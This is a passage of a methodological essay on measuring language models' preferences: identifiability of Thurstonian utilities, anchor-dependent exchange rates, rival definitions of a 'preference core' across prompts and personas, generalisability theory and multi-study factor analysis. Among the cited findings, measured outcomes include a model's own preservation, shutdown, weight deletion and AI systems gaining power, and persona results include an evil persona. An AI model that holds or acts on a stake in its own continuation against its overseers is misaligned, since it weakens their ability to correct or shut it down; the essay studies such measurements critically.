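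Cattelan reviews the main result, which is also Tsai's. Choices cannot distinguish $\Sigma$ from

$$\Sigma + d\mathbf{1}^{\top} + \mathbf{1}d^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $d$ is any list of $n$ numbers, one per item, that leaves a valid covariance matrix. The review gives this pair as an example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.125 & 0 \\ 0.125 & 1.5 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 0.375 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

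The three utilities are uncorrelated in the left matrix, while those of items two and three correlate at 0.27 in the right one. Yet the difference between any two utilities has variance 2 in both matrices. For items two and three, that variance is $1 + 1$ on the left and $1.5 + 1.25 - 2 \times 0.375$ on the right.

Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of thurstonian ranking models* groups matrices of this kind into equivalence classes. *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* (2003) extends the analysis to the constraints that paired comparisons need. For $n$ items, they need $n + 2$ constraints: one for the zero point of the mean utilities, $n$ for the numbers in $d$, and one for the unit. With 50 outcomes, an analyst who leaves the covariance matrix unrestricted must supply 52 constraints. A factor model for $\Sigma$ has fewer parameters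 but still needs restrictions of its own.

Different choices of constraints can give very different correlations. Cattelan reports that Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) set the last item's covariances with all other items to zero and fix the variances of the first and last items at one. In the example, these constraints select the left matrix, which has no correlations. Maydeu-Olivares (2007) instead sets every variance to one and makes the first item's correlations with the others sum to one. For the same choices, that gives a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of items. A researcher who read these numbers as facts about the model would find three unrelated preferences with the 2005 constraints and a common factor with the 2007 ones. Cattelan notes that researchers can recover the whole class of equivalent matrices after fitting one of them. A claim that holds for every matrix in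 the class does not depend on which constraints were chosen.

The noise variances $\sigma_i^2$ within a single context have the same problem. They can be identified in the model of Mazeika and colleagues only because it assumes that the draws are independent. If the draws could be correlated, variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 would fit as well as three equal variances.

### One exchange rate, three anchors

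Researchers often summarise a trade-off by the ratio of two utilities and call it an exchange rate. Suppose two contexts give four items the utilities (4, 2, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2, 0). Moving the zero point gives other versions of the same utilities:

| Zero point | Context 1 | Context 2 | Item 1 ÷ item 2, context 1 | Item 1 ÷ item 2, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 4 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
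| Item 3 | 3, 1, 0, −1 | 3, 1, 0, −2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the items | 2.25, 0.25, −0.75, −1.75 | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Every row implies the same choices. The exchange rate between the first two items seems to depend on context when item 4 is set to zero, but not when item 3 is. When the mean is set to zero, the exchange rate nearly halves.

Ratios of utility differences do not depend on the anchor. Whichever row is used, the gap between items 1 and 2 is twice the gap between items 2 and 3 in both contexts. The gap between items 1 and 2 is also twice the gap between items 3 and 4 in context 1, but equal to it in context 2. So the contexts differ in how far item 4 lies below the other items. Using item 4 as zero makes the ratio of item 1's utility to item 2's differ between contexts too, even though the relative spacing of items 1, 2 and 3 is the same in both.

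With item 4 as the zero point, the exchange rate between items 1 and 2 is $(u_1 - u_4)/(u_2 - u_4)$. This ratio of differences is meaningful, but it depends on all three items, so it is a mistake to read it as a fact about items 1 and 2 alone.

Measures of similarity can also depend on the zero point. The correlation between the two contexts is 0.98 in every row, but the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, is 0.99 when item 4 is the zero point and 0.97 when item 3 is. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity to show that the utilities of more capable models converge. If each model's utilities average zero, cosine similarity equals the correlation, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

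### Five models in five deployment contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four contexts, they told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a fifth, neutral context, they gave it only the question. The model could reason briefly before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered money gained or owed, deaths averted and healthy life-years added in seven world regions, animals saved, AI systems gaining power, the model's own preservation, and world events such as nuclear war. In each context, they asked about every pair ten times in each order and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the choices. This gave 122,500 choices per language model across the five contexts.

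They set the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. They rejected standardising each context because centring each one on its own mean would mix real shifts in utility with a moving baseline. That objection is fair, but the utility of "no change" can also shift between contexts. If it rises by 1 relative to everything else, all 49 other utilities fall by 1 under their anchor, whereas centring on the mean would lower them by only 0.02. An anchor item also adds its estimation error to every other item's utility. In the university data, Barcelona's standard error is 0.043 with Stockholm as zero, and about half of the corresponding variance comes from uncertainty about Stockholm.

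The results on rankings, including the average correlation of 0.96 between contexts and the 60.8% of outcomes that changed rank, do not depend on the zero point or the unit. The share that changed rank ranged from 44% for the smaller Llama to 70% for Qwen and Claude. The correlation stayed high because the broad order held while outcomes of similar value changed places. For outcomes about human life, the rank correlation between the two most dissimilar contexts averaged 0.71, compared with 0.92 for world events. Some of the reversals matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above averting a single death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. In the neutral, news and Reddit contexts, it did so for none of them.

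The finding that the neutral context is not a baseline also does not depend on the anchor, because it is based on rankings and the text of the models' reasoning. Ranks changed most between the neutral and Reddit contexts, by an average of 3.5 places, and the reasoning in the neutral context was formal and unusually hedged.

The exchange-rate result depends on the anchor. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers took the absolute ratio of the two utilities in all five contexts and divided the largest by the smallest. The median was 2.47, and by model it ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. Turning off reasoning lowered Qwen's median from 2.33 to 1.36. Since this measure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, sampling error alone would push it above 1. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, at a factor of 1.55 for the median pair.

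Dividing by a utility close to zero inflates the ratio. If receiving $1 is barely better than "no change", a small shift in its utility can multiply every exchange rate that has it in the denominator. This may explain the extreme values, which exceeded 38 for about one pair in twenty, averaged over models. Taking the absolute value also hides changes of sign, so an outcome that goes from 1 above "no change" to 1 below it keeps the same absolute ratios.

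The anchor itself may also have moved, since Trhlik and colleagues report that Mistral strongly disfavoured the status quo in the Reddit context. A shift in the utility of "no change" would alter all of Mistral's exchange rates, even between outcomes whose relative positions stayed the same. Mistral also had the most extreme values, exceeding 155 for one pair in twenty, although small denominators could produce them too.

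"No change" is still a sensible anchor, because the ratio then compares two improvements over the status quo. The finding that such ratios vary with context is useful if readers interpret them this way, but it doesn't show whether the utilities of the two outcomes changed or the utility of the status quo did.

### Exchange rates measured in quantities

Mazeika and colleagues computed exchange rates differently. They measured utilities for several quantities of each good and fitted a curve, $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$, where $N$ is the number of units of good $X$. The exchange rate between $X$ and $Y$ comes from the quantities with equal utility:

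$$a_X \ln N_X + b_X = a_Y \ln N_Y + b_Y$$

Suppose the utility of $N$ units of $X$ is fitted as $a_X \ln N + b_X$, and likewise for $Y$. Adding a constant to all utilities raises $b_X$ and $b_Y$ equally, so it doesn't affect the exchange rate between $X$ and $Y$, and neither does a change of unit. If both slopes are 1 and $b_Y$ exceeds $b_X$ by 2.3, ten units of $X$ are worth one of $Y$ wherever zero is placed, because $e^{2.3} \approx 10$. "Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is an exchange rate of the same kind, so the choice of zero point cannot explain it.

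A ratio of utilities equals a ratio of amounts only if utility is proportional to amount. Trhlik and colleagues found that the utility of a human life relative to that of $1 million or $100 million varied across contexts by a median factor of 1.89, and concluded that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. But if utility were logarithmic in money, with $1 worth the same as "no change", a life with the same utility as $1 million in one context and 1.89 times that utility in another would go from a monetary equivalent of $1 million to about $220 billion.

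| Result | Depends on the zero point | Depends on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues: rank correlation of 0.96 | No | No |
| 60.8% of outcomes changing rank | No | No |
| Median exchange-rate shift of 2.47 | Yes | No |
| Shift of 1.89 in the value of a life relative to money | Yes | No |
| Mazeika and colleagues: cosine similarity between models | Yes | No |
| Ten American lives for one Japanese life | No | No |

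The choices that Trhlik and colleagues collected could be used to test exchange rates without an anchor. Their outcomes include gains of $1, $100, $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. In each context, an analyst could fit a curve to the utilities of these five gains and find the amount of money that has the same utility as averting a death. If a model ranks averting a death above gaining $100 million, however, that amount would lie outside the range of the data and depend on the shape of the curve.

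## Averages, first components and baseline contexts as rival definitions of the core

Even after an analyst has chosen a zero point and a unit for every context, the response matrix still holds one list of utilities per context, and a preference core should be a single list. There are at least four ways to get from many lists to one:

- average each item's utility over the contexts;
- take the first principal component of the table as it stands, the direction that captures most of its sum of squares;
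- subtract each item's average and then take the first component, the direction with the most variance;
- pick one context as a baseline, such as the default assistant with no persona prompt, and use its utilities.

The small table of three tasks and four contexts shows how much this choice can matter. Its rows were (1, 2, −3) with no persona, (3, −1, −3) for the mathematician, (−1, 1, −2) for the slacker and (1, −2, 4) for the villain.

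| Definition of the core | Prove a theorem | Write a love story | Draft a threatening letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item average | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| First component, uncentred | 0.13 | 0.34 | −0.93 |
| First component, centred | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| No persona | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The signs of the two components are arbitrary, and here the letter is negative in both. The theorem ranks above the love story under the average but below it under the other three definitions. More data would not remove this difference, because the four definitions specify different quantities.

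### What centring removes

Centring a table means subtracting each item's average over contexts from that item's column. It is a separate step from setting a zero point, which shifts a whole row. If $m$ is the list of item averages and $S$ the covariance matrix of the items over $C$ contexts, then, as Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, writes it,

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c x_c x_c^{\top} = m m^{\top} + S$$

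The uncentred component comes from the left-hand side and the centred one from $S$ alone. Anything all contexts share goes into $m$, so the centred component describes only how the contexts differ.

Suppose four items have utilities (2.2, 0.8, −1.2, −1.8) in one context and (1.8, 1.2, −0.8, −2.2) in another. The items have the same ranking in both contexts, and their average utilities are (2, 1, −1, −2). The first uncentred component points in the direction of these averages and captures 98.4% of the sum of squares. The first centred component, (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), is at right angles to the averages. It explains 100% of the variance left after subtracting them, but that variance is only 1.6% of the original sum of squares. A researcher who reported only the centred component would therefore leave out the ranking shared by both contexts.

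Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, work out when the two components coincide. They are the same if the averages happen to point along the first centred component. Otherwise the uncentred component moves towards the averages as these grow relative to the variation. Rearranging their bound gives

$$\cos^2\theta \ge 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

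where $\theta$ is the angle between the uncentred component and the averages, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S$. In the miniature table $\lambda_{\max}$ is 9.9 and $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the actual cosine is 0.75.

Centring is also easy to overlook in practice. Kim and You point out that standard covariance functions centre the data automatically, while a singular value decomposition does not unless the programmer adds the step. Of two scripts written to compute "the first principal component", one can therefore return a shared ranking and the other a contrast between contexts.

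One reason Honeine gives for leaving data uncentred is that their distance from the origin may be informative. This reason is weaker for fitted utilities, because the analyst chose the origin. Adding 10 to every utility, for example, would make the first uncentred component weight all items almost equally. Setting each context's average utility to zero removes the effect of such a shift.

### One axis, opposite preferences

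Now suppose two contexts give four items the utilities (2, 1, −1, −2) and a third gives the reverse, (−2, −1, 1, 2). All three rows lie on one line through zero, so a single component fits them exactly, with or without centring. But the third context ranks the items in the opposite order, so a component that fits every context need not be a preference they share.

The difference is visible in the scores on the uncentred component, which are 3.16, 3.16 and −3.16. It is not visible in the component or its percentage, because $(-x_c)(-x_c)^{\top} = x_c x_c^{\top}$, so reversing every preference in a context leaves the uncentred matrix unchanged. Anyone who offers an uncentred component as a core therefore needs to show that its scores have the same sign in every context.

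The reversal does shrink the item average to (0.67, 0.33, −0.33, −0.67), which accounts for only 11% of the sum of squares. With equal numbers of contexts on each side, the average would be zero, while the first component would still explain 100%.

There is a simple formula for how much the average captures. If each context's utilities have mean zero and variance one across items, and $\bar r$ is the mean correlation between pairs of contexts, the average accounts for

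$$\frac{1+(C-1)\,\bar r}{C}$$

of the sum of squares. In the example $\bar r$ is −1/3, which gives 1/9. Applied to ranks, the mean correlation of 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found between five deployment contexts gives about 97%, so for the broad order of outcomes the average is a good summary of those contexts.

The formula also gives a floor. Even when four contexts are unrelated ($\bar r = 0$), their average captures a quarter of the sum of squares and correlates at 0.5 with each of them, because each context is part of the average. Comparing a context with the average of the *other* contexts removes this effect.

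### The prompts set the weights

Averages and components both depend on how many contexts of each kind the table contains. Suppose two items have utilities, measured against a fixed status quo, of (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another. The uncentred matrix is then the identity, so every direction captures 50% of the sum of squares and the first component is undetermined. If the first context appears ten times instead of once, the first component becomes (1, 0), which captures about 91% of the sum of squares, and the average moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.91, 0.09).

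| Rows | Item average | First uncentred component | Its share | First centred component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) once, (0, 1) once | (0.50, 0.50) | undetermined | 50% | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (1, 0) ten times, (0, 1) once | (0.91, 0.09) | (1, 0) | 91% | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (1, 0) once, (0, 1) ten times | (0.09, 0.91) | (0, 1) | 91% | (0.71, −0.71) |

The model is the same in every row of this table, yet a researcher could report a core that consists wholly of the first item or wholly of the second, and cite 91% in support of either. The centred component stays the same only because two distinct contexts can differ in just one direction. With three or more, repeating contexts changes it too.

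Nobody pastes the same prompt into a study ten times, but ten lightly varied helpful personas and one villain have nearly the same effect.

The units of the utilities also implicitly weight the contexts. Doubling all the utilities in one context counts as much in the uncentred matrix as including that context four times, so contexts with utilities (2, 0) and (0, 1) give a first component of (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of the sum of squares. When Gilg and colleagues compared their personas topic by topic, they standardised the utilities within each persona, which gives every persona equal weight. A persona with hardly any preferences then counts as much as one with strong preferences, and standardising scales up its noise.

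*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses the same problem for benchmark scores, where near-duplicate tasks can dominate an average. Unlike voters, tasks have no claim to equal treatment, so an analyst can give less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It is hard to do this smoothly, so that nearly identical tasks get similar weights. The paper shows that one earlier scheme can give two such tasks very different weights.

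Applying the idea to prompts requires a measure of distance between them, and the choice of measure can change which prompts are kept. Gilg and colleagues tested a poet persona and Aura, an AI persona that believes it has subjective experience. The two prompts describe different characters, but the utilities they produced correlated at 0.79, so the researchers treated them as redundant and kept only Aura. Comparing the prompts' wording instead might have led them to keep both.

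Another option is to weight contexts by how often they occur in deployment. The average is then well defined as an item's mean utility over the model's actual use. However, the core would also depend on how people use the model. If more people started using it to write fiction, the core would change even though the model had not.

### The default assistant as the reference point

Defining the core as the preferences measured in a baseline context requires no choice of weights or axes, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Gilg and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B without a persona prompt as their baseline and called it the Assistant, because they assumed that post-training makes a helpful assistant the model's default. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. When they measured 200 tasks again with it, the utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured without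 it.

That makes the Assistant a stable reference, but stability under one small change of wording does not show that it underlies the other personas. The neutral context in Trhlik and colleagues' study was among the most divergent of the five. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. By the formula above, the average of those two standardised profiles therefore accounts for about 43% of their sum of squares, compared with 50% for two uncorrelated profiles.

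The model's internal activity shows more clearly what the two have in common. Gilg and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on the Assistant's choices to pairs of replies on the same topic, one harmful and one benign. Without a persona, the probe scored the harmful replies 4.52 lower than the benign ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. For a comparison probe that used only an embedding of the text, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. This looks like the three-context example inside a network, with harmful content at opposite ends of a common axis for different personas.

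They also tested the idea that every persona is a mask over the same underlying assistant. If that were true, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's utilities. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six personas, controlling for the utilities of the persona being predicted. The predictions correlated at 0.672 with the utilities of the persona used for training and at 0.293 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's utilities, the Assistant had the second-highest correlation, behind the mathematician and roughly level with Aura and a power-hungry strategist. They concluded that there is no clear persona-independent attractor.

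This is decent evidence against using the Assistant as the core, at least for this model and these prompts. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of core, because controlling for the predicted persona's own utilities also removes any preference that all personas share, so the test could not have detected one.

The probe does not identify a unique core either, and Gilg and colleagues do not claim that it does. They removed its direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. Under a set of other persona prompts, the second probe's median correlation with utilities was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first.

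A baseline can also lie far from an average in a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the mean activations for each. They subtracted the mean over characters and computed principal components, so the first component is the direction along which the characters differ most. It runs from fantastical figures such as bards and leviathans to evaluators and reviewers, with similar loadings in all three models. On this component, the default assistant sits within 3% of one end of the range, far from the average over characters, whereas on the other leading components it lies well inside the range.

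Lu and colleagues ultimately defined the axis as the default assistant's activations minus the average over characters, rather than as the first component. The two directions were similar, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, but the researchers recommend the subtraction because another model's first component might not be an assistant axis. This advice is sensible for utilities too, because a difference between two named things keeps its meaning when the set of prompts changes, even if its value shifts, while a first component can come to represent something else.

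### Shared across questionnaires, divided across models

Plisiecki and colleagues found a first component that explained 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. This component is a pattern across the questionnaires rather than something all the models have in common. It correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the questionnaires, on subjects ranging from empathy to the need for certainty.

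The models, however, are spread out along it, even those from the same developer. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini-2.5-Pro −7.54. The analysis standardised every column across models, which removes whatever the models agree on, and the researchers had already deleted items that received identical answers from all the models used to estimate the weights.

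The percentage also depends on how the researchers condensed each questionnaire. They analyzed each one separately and kept only its first dimension. When the models with complete answers outnumbered the items, they used factor analysis with a rotation that allows correlated factors. Otherwise they used principal components. They describe the first rotated factor as "a chosen summary" that need not be the direction of greatest variance.

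The share of item variance this step keeps varies widely between questionnaires. The first dimension accounts for 64% in a symptom inventory and 12% in a scale of the Protestant work ethic, where three further factors were set aside. For COPE, a coping inventory, the first component accounts for 100% only because two models answered every item, and two points always lie on a line. The other 48 models had no usable score and received a zero.

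Summarising items before extracting a component can greatly raise the percentage of variance that the component explains. Suppose 900 items all load 0.5 on one factor and otherwise vary independently. Any two items correlate at 0.25, and the first component explains 25% of the items' variance. If the same items are grouped into 45 questionnaires of 20 items each, the questionnaire totals correlate at 0.87, because the independent parts average out, and the first component explains 87% of the totals' variance. The 47.1% is a share of the variance of the summaries, as Plisiecki and colleagues say, so it is not comparable with a percentage computed from individual items.

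Another test of a preference core is whether the component persists when the prompt changes. The first component explained 41.3% of the variance under the prompt that asked models to answer as themselves, nearly as much as under the neutral prompt. But a model's position on the component seems to depend a good deal on the prompt. On a related score, which correlated at 0.864 with the original component, the rankings of models under the two prompts correlated at only 0.482.

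### Dividing the variance instead of finding axes

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, does not use components. It treats a measurement as one draw from all those that someone could have made with other questions, raters or occasions, and estimates how much of the variance comes from each of these sources.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied it to preferences. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes relevant to model welfare, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. It used five prompt formats, called instruments, which serve as the contexts here. The first three were a forced choice between two outcomes, a prediction of the model's own upcoming choice, and a direct request for an exchange rate. The other two tested how bad an outcome must get before the model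 gives up points to avoid it, one graded in numbers and the other in words. Each model answered every question five times.

After standardisation, the score of outcome $o$ for model $m$ under instrument $i$ in repeat $t$ breaks down as

$$x_{miot} = \mu + a_o + b_{mo} + c_{io} + d_{mio} + e_{miot}$$

| Term | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_o$ | ranking common to all models and instruments | 0.188 | 17.9% |
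| $b_{mo}$ | a model's own departures that hold across instruments | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| $c_{io}$ | effects of an instrument on all models alike | 0.312 | 29.7% |
| $d_{mio}$ | a model's own departures under one instrument | 0.196 | 18.6% |
| $e_{miot}$ | differences between repeats | 0.328 | 31.1% |

Rotation cannot change these numbers, because each term belongs to a labelled set of rows and columns and is not multiplied by any unknown quantity. For instance, the variance of $b_{mo}$ is the average covariance between a model's departures under one instrument and its departures under another. The analysis does not show what the departures represent. A researcher could factor-analyse them to find out, but would then face the rotation problem again.

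The method needs repeated measurements in each cell as well as a fully crossed design. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had only one score per cell, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from random error. Without repeats, Hung's study could not have separated $d$ from $e$, which together account for about half the variance.

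A variance decomposition is also a stricter test of stability than a component. In the example with two contexts and their reversal, one component explained everything, but the usual estimate of the item variance is −1.11, which analysts set to zero. In generalisability theory, a preference is stable only if it keeps its direction, and a reversal counts as interaction.

### What the 87.6% refers to

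Hung's headline result is that the three-way interaction $d$ makes up 87.6% of the total of $d$ and the model-by-outcome term $b$ (0.196 of 0.224). To see what this share would be if instruments made no difference, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed profile. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, well below the observed 87.6%, so the instruments clearly matter.

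The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that another draw of instruments and repeats would reproduce. With five of each,

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} = 0.348$$

With one instrument and one repeat it falls to 0.051.

Both figures cover only what is distinctive about each model, because the ratio leaves out $a_o$, the ranking that all the models share. Leaving it out is right for comparing models, but Hung also concludes that a claim that a model prefers one outcome to another is not about the model unless it names the instrument. A single model's preferences include the part it shares with other models. When $a$ is added to $b$ and $c$ to $d$, about 30% of the variance attached to outcomes holds across instruments, and the coefficient for a model's whole ranking is about 0.65 with five instruments and five repeats, or about 0.21 with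 one of each. Hung's warning about single-instrument studies still holds after this correction, but in a milder form.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) draws a related distinction between relative reliability, which applies to comparisons, and absolute reliability, which counts more sources of error. An instrument that ranks shutdown too low for every model doesn't distort comparisons between models, but it misleads someone who wants to know where one model ranks shutdown.

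The same caution applies to individual outcomes. Hung computed a reliability coefficient for each, ranging from 0.894 for human oversight to zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory continuity and leaving a distressing conversation. These coefficients measure how stable the differences between models are. The coefficient for running as many parallel instances was only 0.255, but the models hardly differed on that outcome under any instrument, so the low reliability may simply mean that they agree.

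### Exclusions and standardisation

The analysis of variance needs a score in every cell, and three of the eight models were missing some. Hung therefore dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama, so the results above cover only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. Hermes reached the response length limit in 32.4% of its responses. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered exactly zero whenever it gave a usable exchange rate, so there was no ranking to analyse.

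The exclusions were not random, and they may have affected the result. When rankings are averaged over instruments, those of the five remaining models correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, while Claude's correlate with theirs at 0.13 to 0.54. Removing an unusual model leaves less variance between models for $b$ to capture. It is hard to say how much of Claude's distance from the other models comes from its preferences and how much from its refusals.

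The five instruments return utilities, thresholds and logarithms of exchange rates, which have no common unit, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. This also sets the effects of model, instrument and their interaction to zero. The study therefore cannot show whether one model is more willing than another to accept all the outcomes, or whether its preferences are stronger. Standardising also gives flat profiles the same spread as steep ones. Gemini answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, but after standardisation the few other answers gave its profile as much variance as any other.

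These problems probably do not account for the headline figure. Hung recomputed it leaving out each instrument in turn and got between 81.3% and 93.4%. Leaving out each model in turn gave 78.4% to 92.5%. If the error variance and the total of $b$ and $d$ stayed the same, that second range would correspond to coefficients between about 0.24 and 0.50.

Five models are few for this kind of estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied safety scores under different ways of running a model, also used five in its main analysis and reports a coefficient of 0.251. Resampling the models gave a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

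### The universe of prompts

Generalisability theory replaces the choice of axes with an assumption about sampling. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) states that the tasks and raters in the study count as representative samples from larger universes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three prompting strategies as samples from the strategies in common use. Nobody has a list of all the ways of asking a language model what it prefers, so the choice of instruments still determines how much weight each way of asking gets.

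Hung compared five instruments. Averaged over models, the rankings from the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two threshold tests at 0.86. These two pairs of instruments did not agree with each other. The forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical threshold test and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung could not fully rule out that the verbal test was scored in the wrong direction, but that error would not explain the 0.01 correlation with the numerical test.

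Two of the ten possible pairs of instruments are near-duplicates, so the five instruments behave more like three. Because $b$ is an average over all ten pairs, the model-by-outcome share would be 20% if the models' own departures agreed perfectly within those two pairs and not at all elsewhere. Hung found 12.4%, so even that small stable part might reflect similar questions getting similar answers.

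Collecting more data with the same instruments or prompts raises the coefficient only a little. In Hung's projections, doubling the repeats from five to ten raises it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds the same pattern in probe scores on four models, where differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The coefficient would reach 0.021 with unlimited test items and 0.541 with unlimited prompt wrappers (the text placed around each item).

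Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 instruments to reach 0.80. That figure assumes each new instrument is an independent draw. Adding 33 more variations on the forced choice would satisfy the formula without reducing the disagreement between families.

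## Separating shared factors from context-specific ones

Hung's decomposition estimates how much of the variance in preferences holds across contexts, but does not identify the preferences that account for that share. The multi-study factor model is designed to estimate both. It includes shared factors, which have the same loadings in every context, and factors specific to one context.

### One covariance matrix per context

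De Vito, Bellio and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-study Factor Analysis*, developed the model to find patterns of gene activity that recur across studies of ovarian cancer. For row $i$ in context $c$,

$$x_{ic} = \mu_c + \Lambda f_{ic} + \Gamma_c\, g_{ic} + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

The shared factors have loadings $\Lambda$ and scores $f_{ic}$, and the context-specific factors have loadings $\Gamma_c$ and scores $g_{ic}$. If all the scores are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance matrix of the items in context $c$ is

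$$\Sigma_c = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Gamma_c\Gamma_c^{\top} + \Psi_c$$

These terms are a shared low-rank part, a context-specific low-rank part, and item noise. The item means drop out, so the model again doesn't capture a preference that every row holds equally.

Estimating a covariance matrix for each context requires many rows per context. The rows could be different language models, or repeated runs of one model if the goal is to study randomness in its answers. Gilg and colleagues' table of one model under sixteen prompts would not be enough, because it has only one row per context. De Vito and colleagues' estimation method essentially needs more rows than items in every context. Their simulated studies each had between 140 and 578 rows.

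Most of these methods come from genomics, and researchers have also applied them to diets, chemical exposure and bird sightings. The preference examples below are invented.

### Variance that can change sides

Suppose many models rate three maths tasks and three writing tasks in two contexts. In both, a general willingness factor loads 0.6 on every task, and a contrast factor loads 0.4 on the maths tasks and −0.4 on the writing tasks. Each task has error variance 0.48. Two tasks of the same kind then have covariance $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, and two of different kinds have $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$. At least four versions of the model fit these numbers perfectly:

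| Version | Shared part | Specific part, the same in both contexts | Shared portion of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | willingness | contrast | 69% |
| 2 | willingness and half the contrast variance | the other half | 85% |
| 3 | willingness and contrast | nothing | 100% |
| 4 | nothing | willingness and contrast | 0% |

Chandra, Dunson and Xu (2023), in *Inferring Covariance Structure from Multiple Data Sources via Subspace Factor Analysis*, call this problem information switching. More models would not help distinguish the four versions, since they all imply the same covariance matrices. If the number of specific factors is not limited, the analyst can produce version 4 for any data by appending the columns of $\Lambda$ to every $\Gamma_c$ and then setting $\Lambda$ to zero.

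Roy, Lavine and colleagues (2019) warn in *Perturbed factor analysis* that the multi-study model can fit well by shrinking the shared part and enlarging the specific ones. In one of their simulations, with ten groups of 50 rows and five true shared factors, a Bayesian version of the model returned shared loadings close to zero. Such switching is a likely but unproven explanation, because the simulated groups did not follow the multi-study model exactly.

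An obvious convention is to treat as much as possible as shared, which selects version 3. This is reasonable because "shared factor" means a factor with the same loadings in every context. But identical loadings don't show that a model that leans towards maths in one context also does so in the other, because the models' scores in the two contexts could still be unrelated.

If the same models answer in both contexts, the covariances between contexts can show this. Suppose each model's willingness carries over completely. The ratings of two maths tasks, one from each context, then have covariance 0.52 if the model's leaning towards maths also carries over, and 0.36 if that leaning is unrelated between contexts. The multi-study model does not use these covariances because it treats rows in different contexts as independent. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in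 nutrition and genomics data* (Liang, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that data recording different types of variables for the same people need other methods, because the observations are not independent.

### Present in two contexts, absent from a third

If we add a third context in which only willingness affects the ratings, every pair of tasks there has covariance 0.36, and the contrast can no longer be shared. Sharing it would add 0.16 to the covariance between two maths tasks in that context, and a specific factor would need negative variance to remove it.

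The data therefore show where the contrast occurs, but whether it belongs to the preference core depends on how the core is defined. If the core includes only factors found in every context, the contrast is excluded. Adding a context can then remove factors from the core but never add any, so a single unusual persona can shrink it a great deal. If the core includes factors found in most contexts, the contrast is included, but researchers have to decide how many contexts are enough.

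The strict definition is also sensitive to tiny effects. If the contrast loads 0.1 in the third context instead of zero, it is present in all three. The shared part can then include 0.01 of the contrast's variance, while the other 0.15 stays specific to the first two contexts. An analyst who counts directions would report two shared factors, although the second accounts for very little variance common to all three contexts. Forty models would be far too few to distinguish a loading of 0.1 from zero in this example.

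*Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* uses a threshold to decide which factors are shared. It finds the main directions of variation in each context, averages the projections onto them, and keeps the directions whose value in the average is close to 1. In the example, willingness gets 1 and the contrast gets 2/3. With 40 contexts, a factor missing from just one would get 0.975, and estimation error could easily hide the difference from 1.

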